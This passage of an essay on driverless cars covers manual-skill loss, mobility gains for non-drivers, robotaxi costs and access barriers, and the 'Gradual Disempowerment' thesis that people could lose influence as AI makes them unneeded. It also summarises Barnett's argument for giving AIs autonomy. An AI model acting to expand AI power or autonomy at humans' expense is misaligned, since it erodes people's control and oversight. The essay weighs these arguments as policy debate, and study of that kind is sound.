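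People could also keep a skill by using it now and then. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The owner of a driverless car could likewise drive it herself on Sundays. But Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that many airlines discourage or forbid manual flying on ordinary flights, and that pilots avoid it because they fear monitoring systems will record a small deviation. If an insurer recorded the car owner's every mistake, she might be equally reluctant to practise.

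### Who could travel more

For people who can't drive, step 5 could work in reverse. In a 2017 federal survey, about 25 million Americans reported a disability that limited their travel, and 3.6 million of them said it kept them at home. Many others are too young to drive or can't afford a car. Americans typically outlive their ability to drive safely by about seven to ten years, so most people who live long enough will eventually be unable to drive safely.

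Older people who stop driving have nearly twice the odds of symptoms of depression, according to a 2016 review by researchers at Columbia University. Illness probably explains some of this link, by making people both stop driving and feel depressed. Robotaxis could help people who miss seeing their friends, but wouldn't replace driving for those who enjoyed it.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University estimated in 2016 that Americans could travel an extra 295 billion miles a year by car, an increase of 14%, if nobody had to drive. They assumed that non-drivers would travel as much as drivers of the same age and sex, and that older people and those with medical conditions would travel as much as healthier adults. They meant the figure as an upper limit. It leaves out the cost of the rides, and some people stay at home because they are ill rather than because they lack a driver.

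A trial in Sacramento came closer to real behaviour. Researchers at the University of California gave 43 households a free chauffeur for a week or two, to imitate owning a driverless car. The households' cars covered about 60% more miles, with the biggest percentage increases among those who had found it hard to get around. But more than half of the extra miles were driven without anyone from the household in the car, because people sent the chauffeur on errands. They also made about 10% fewer trips on foot, although nobody had restricted walking. The trial exaggerates the benefits of a driverless car, because the chauffeur was free and could carry the shopping, but it shows that the same service can help some people go out more while allowing others to stay at home.

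Many of the people with the most to gain from driverless taxis would be unable to afford them. Two return trips a week, four miles each way, would cost about $3,800 a year at Waymo's current San Francisco fares, or $1,100 at the fare McKinsey hopes for in 2035. Someone living on a disability pension might manage $1,100 but hardly $3,800. A city could subsidise the rides, as many already subsidise door-to-door vans for disabled people.

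Other barriers would remain even if rides were free. Robotaxi companies mostly take bookings through an app, and about a fifth of Americans over 65 have no smartphone. A wheelchair user needs a vehicle with a ramp, and in 2025 Waymo was still meeting such requests with human-driven vans. A frail passenger may need an arm to lean on between the front door and the car, and a robotaxi has no driver to offer one. People in the countryside, where buses are rare and distances are long, will probably wait longest for robotaxis.

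Some people who have never driven could end up worse off. If robotaxis take half the passengers from a bus route and the city then cancels it, anyone who can't afford a robotaxi would be left with neither. This would be another example of Illich's radical monopoly.

### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over much more than the roads, even if no AI seizes power.

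Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people deliberately influence them, by voting or choosing what to buy. Another is that these institutions need people. Companies need workers, who earn wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. If AI does the work instead, that reason weakens, since a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less to fear from unhappy citizens.

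People's deliberate influence would then weaken too. People without wages can't boycott much, and workers a company doesn't need can't usefully strike. Companies could spend their growing wealth on lobbying and persuasion, making it harder for voters to protect their remaining influence. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss, in which people stay comfortable but decide less and less, from an absolute one, in which they struggle to get food or energy. They think the process could become irreversible and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

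Driving illustrates parts of this on a small scale. Taxi drivers can disrupt a city by striking, which gives them some power over its transport rules. Once robotaxis carry most passengers, few people will notice a strike, and the drivers' unions will have to rely on votes and sympathy. The hospital that turned half its car park into a pick-up bay also paid less attention to drivers as it came to need them less. The teenager who never learns to drive because she expects driving to die out is an example of what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment".

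But the technician has lost only one of her roles. The hospital still needs her work and the city her taxes, and the robotaxi company needs her fares. She can vote for a mayor who wants more bus lanes. The larger thesis holds only if machines replace people in nearly everything at once, and we can't tell from driverless cars whether that will happen.

History also suggests that being needed matters less than the thesis implies. American pedestrians in the 1920s were workers, taxpayers and voters, but they still lost the streets to cars. Disabled Americans, many of them jobless, won a legal right to accessible buses in 1990. However, they had allies who were needed, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about a world in which hardly anybody is needed.

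Another objection is that people fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes such scenarios for including feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it. Opposition to robotaxis and delivery robots so far supports this objection. Kulveit and colleagues also expect resistance, but think competition will weaken it over time. Waymo has kept expanding through several years of protest, so the opposition may only have delayed its expansion.

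Handing over decisions is also not obviously a loss. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that an AI that does what people want could increase their effective control. A self-driving car chooses the lane, but a blind man who can use one to leave home whenever he likes has more control over his day than when he had to wait for a lift.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, argues in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025) that a group can lose most of its relative power without its members being worse off. For example, the landed aristocracy dominated Europe before the Industrial Revolution and had much less power afterwards, but many aristocrats invested in industry and prospered. Barnett thinks humanity's relative power could decline just as peacefully, and that this might even be good overall, because advanced AIs could also have preferences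 that matter morally.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud uses the same history as a warning. He describes aristocrats who owned the land and had all the political connections, yet mostly missed out on an enormous new source of wealth. Both accounts can be true, since the aristocrats who did well were largely those who bought a share of the new industry. In a comment on Barnett's essay, Lukas Finnveden wrote that the aristocrats' rivals rose by earning wages. He doubted that AIs could do the same, because so many copies would compete for work that their pay would fall to subsistence. Robotaxis are paid no wages, so if the business becomes profitable, the money that once went to drivers will go to Alphabet's shareholders.

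Whether a declining group suffers therefore depends a good deal on what else its members own. Many of New York's taxi drivers had borrowed heavily to buy a medallion, the city's licence to operate a yellow cab, which cost over a million dollars in 2014. Within about four years, competition from Uber and Lyft had pushed the price below $200,000, and some owners went bankrupt. The technician's old car could lose all its value and do her far less harm, as long as the hospital still needs a technician.
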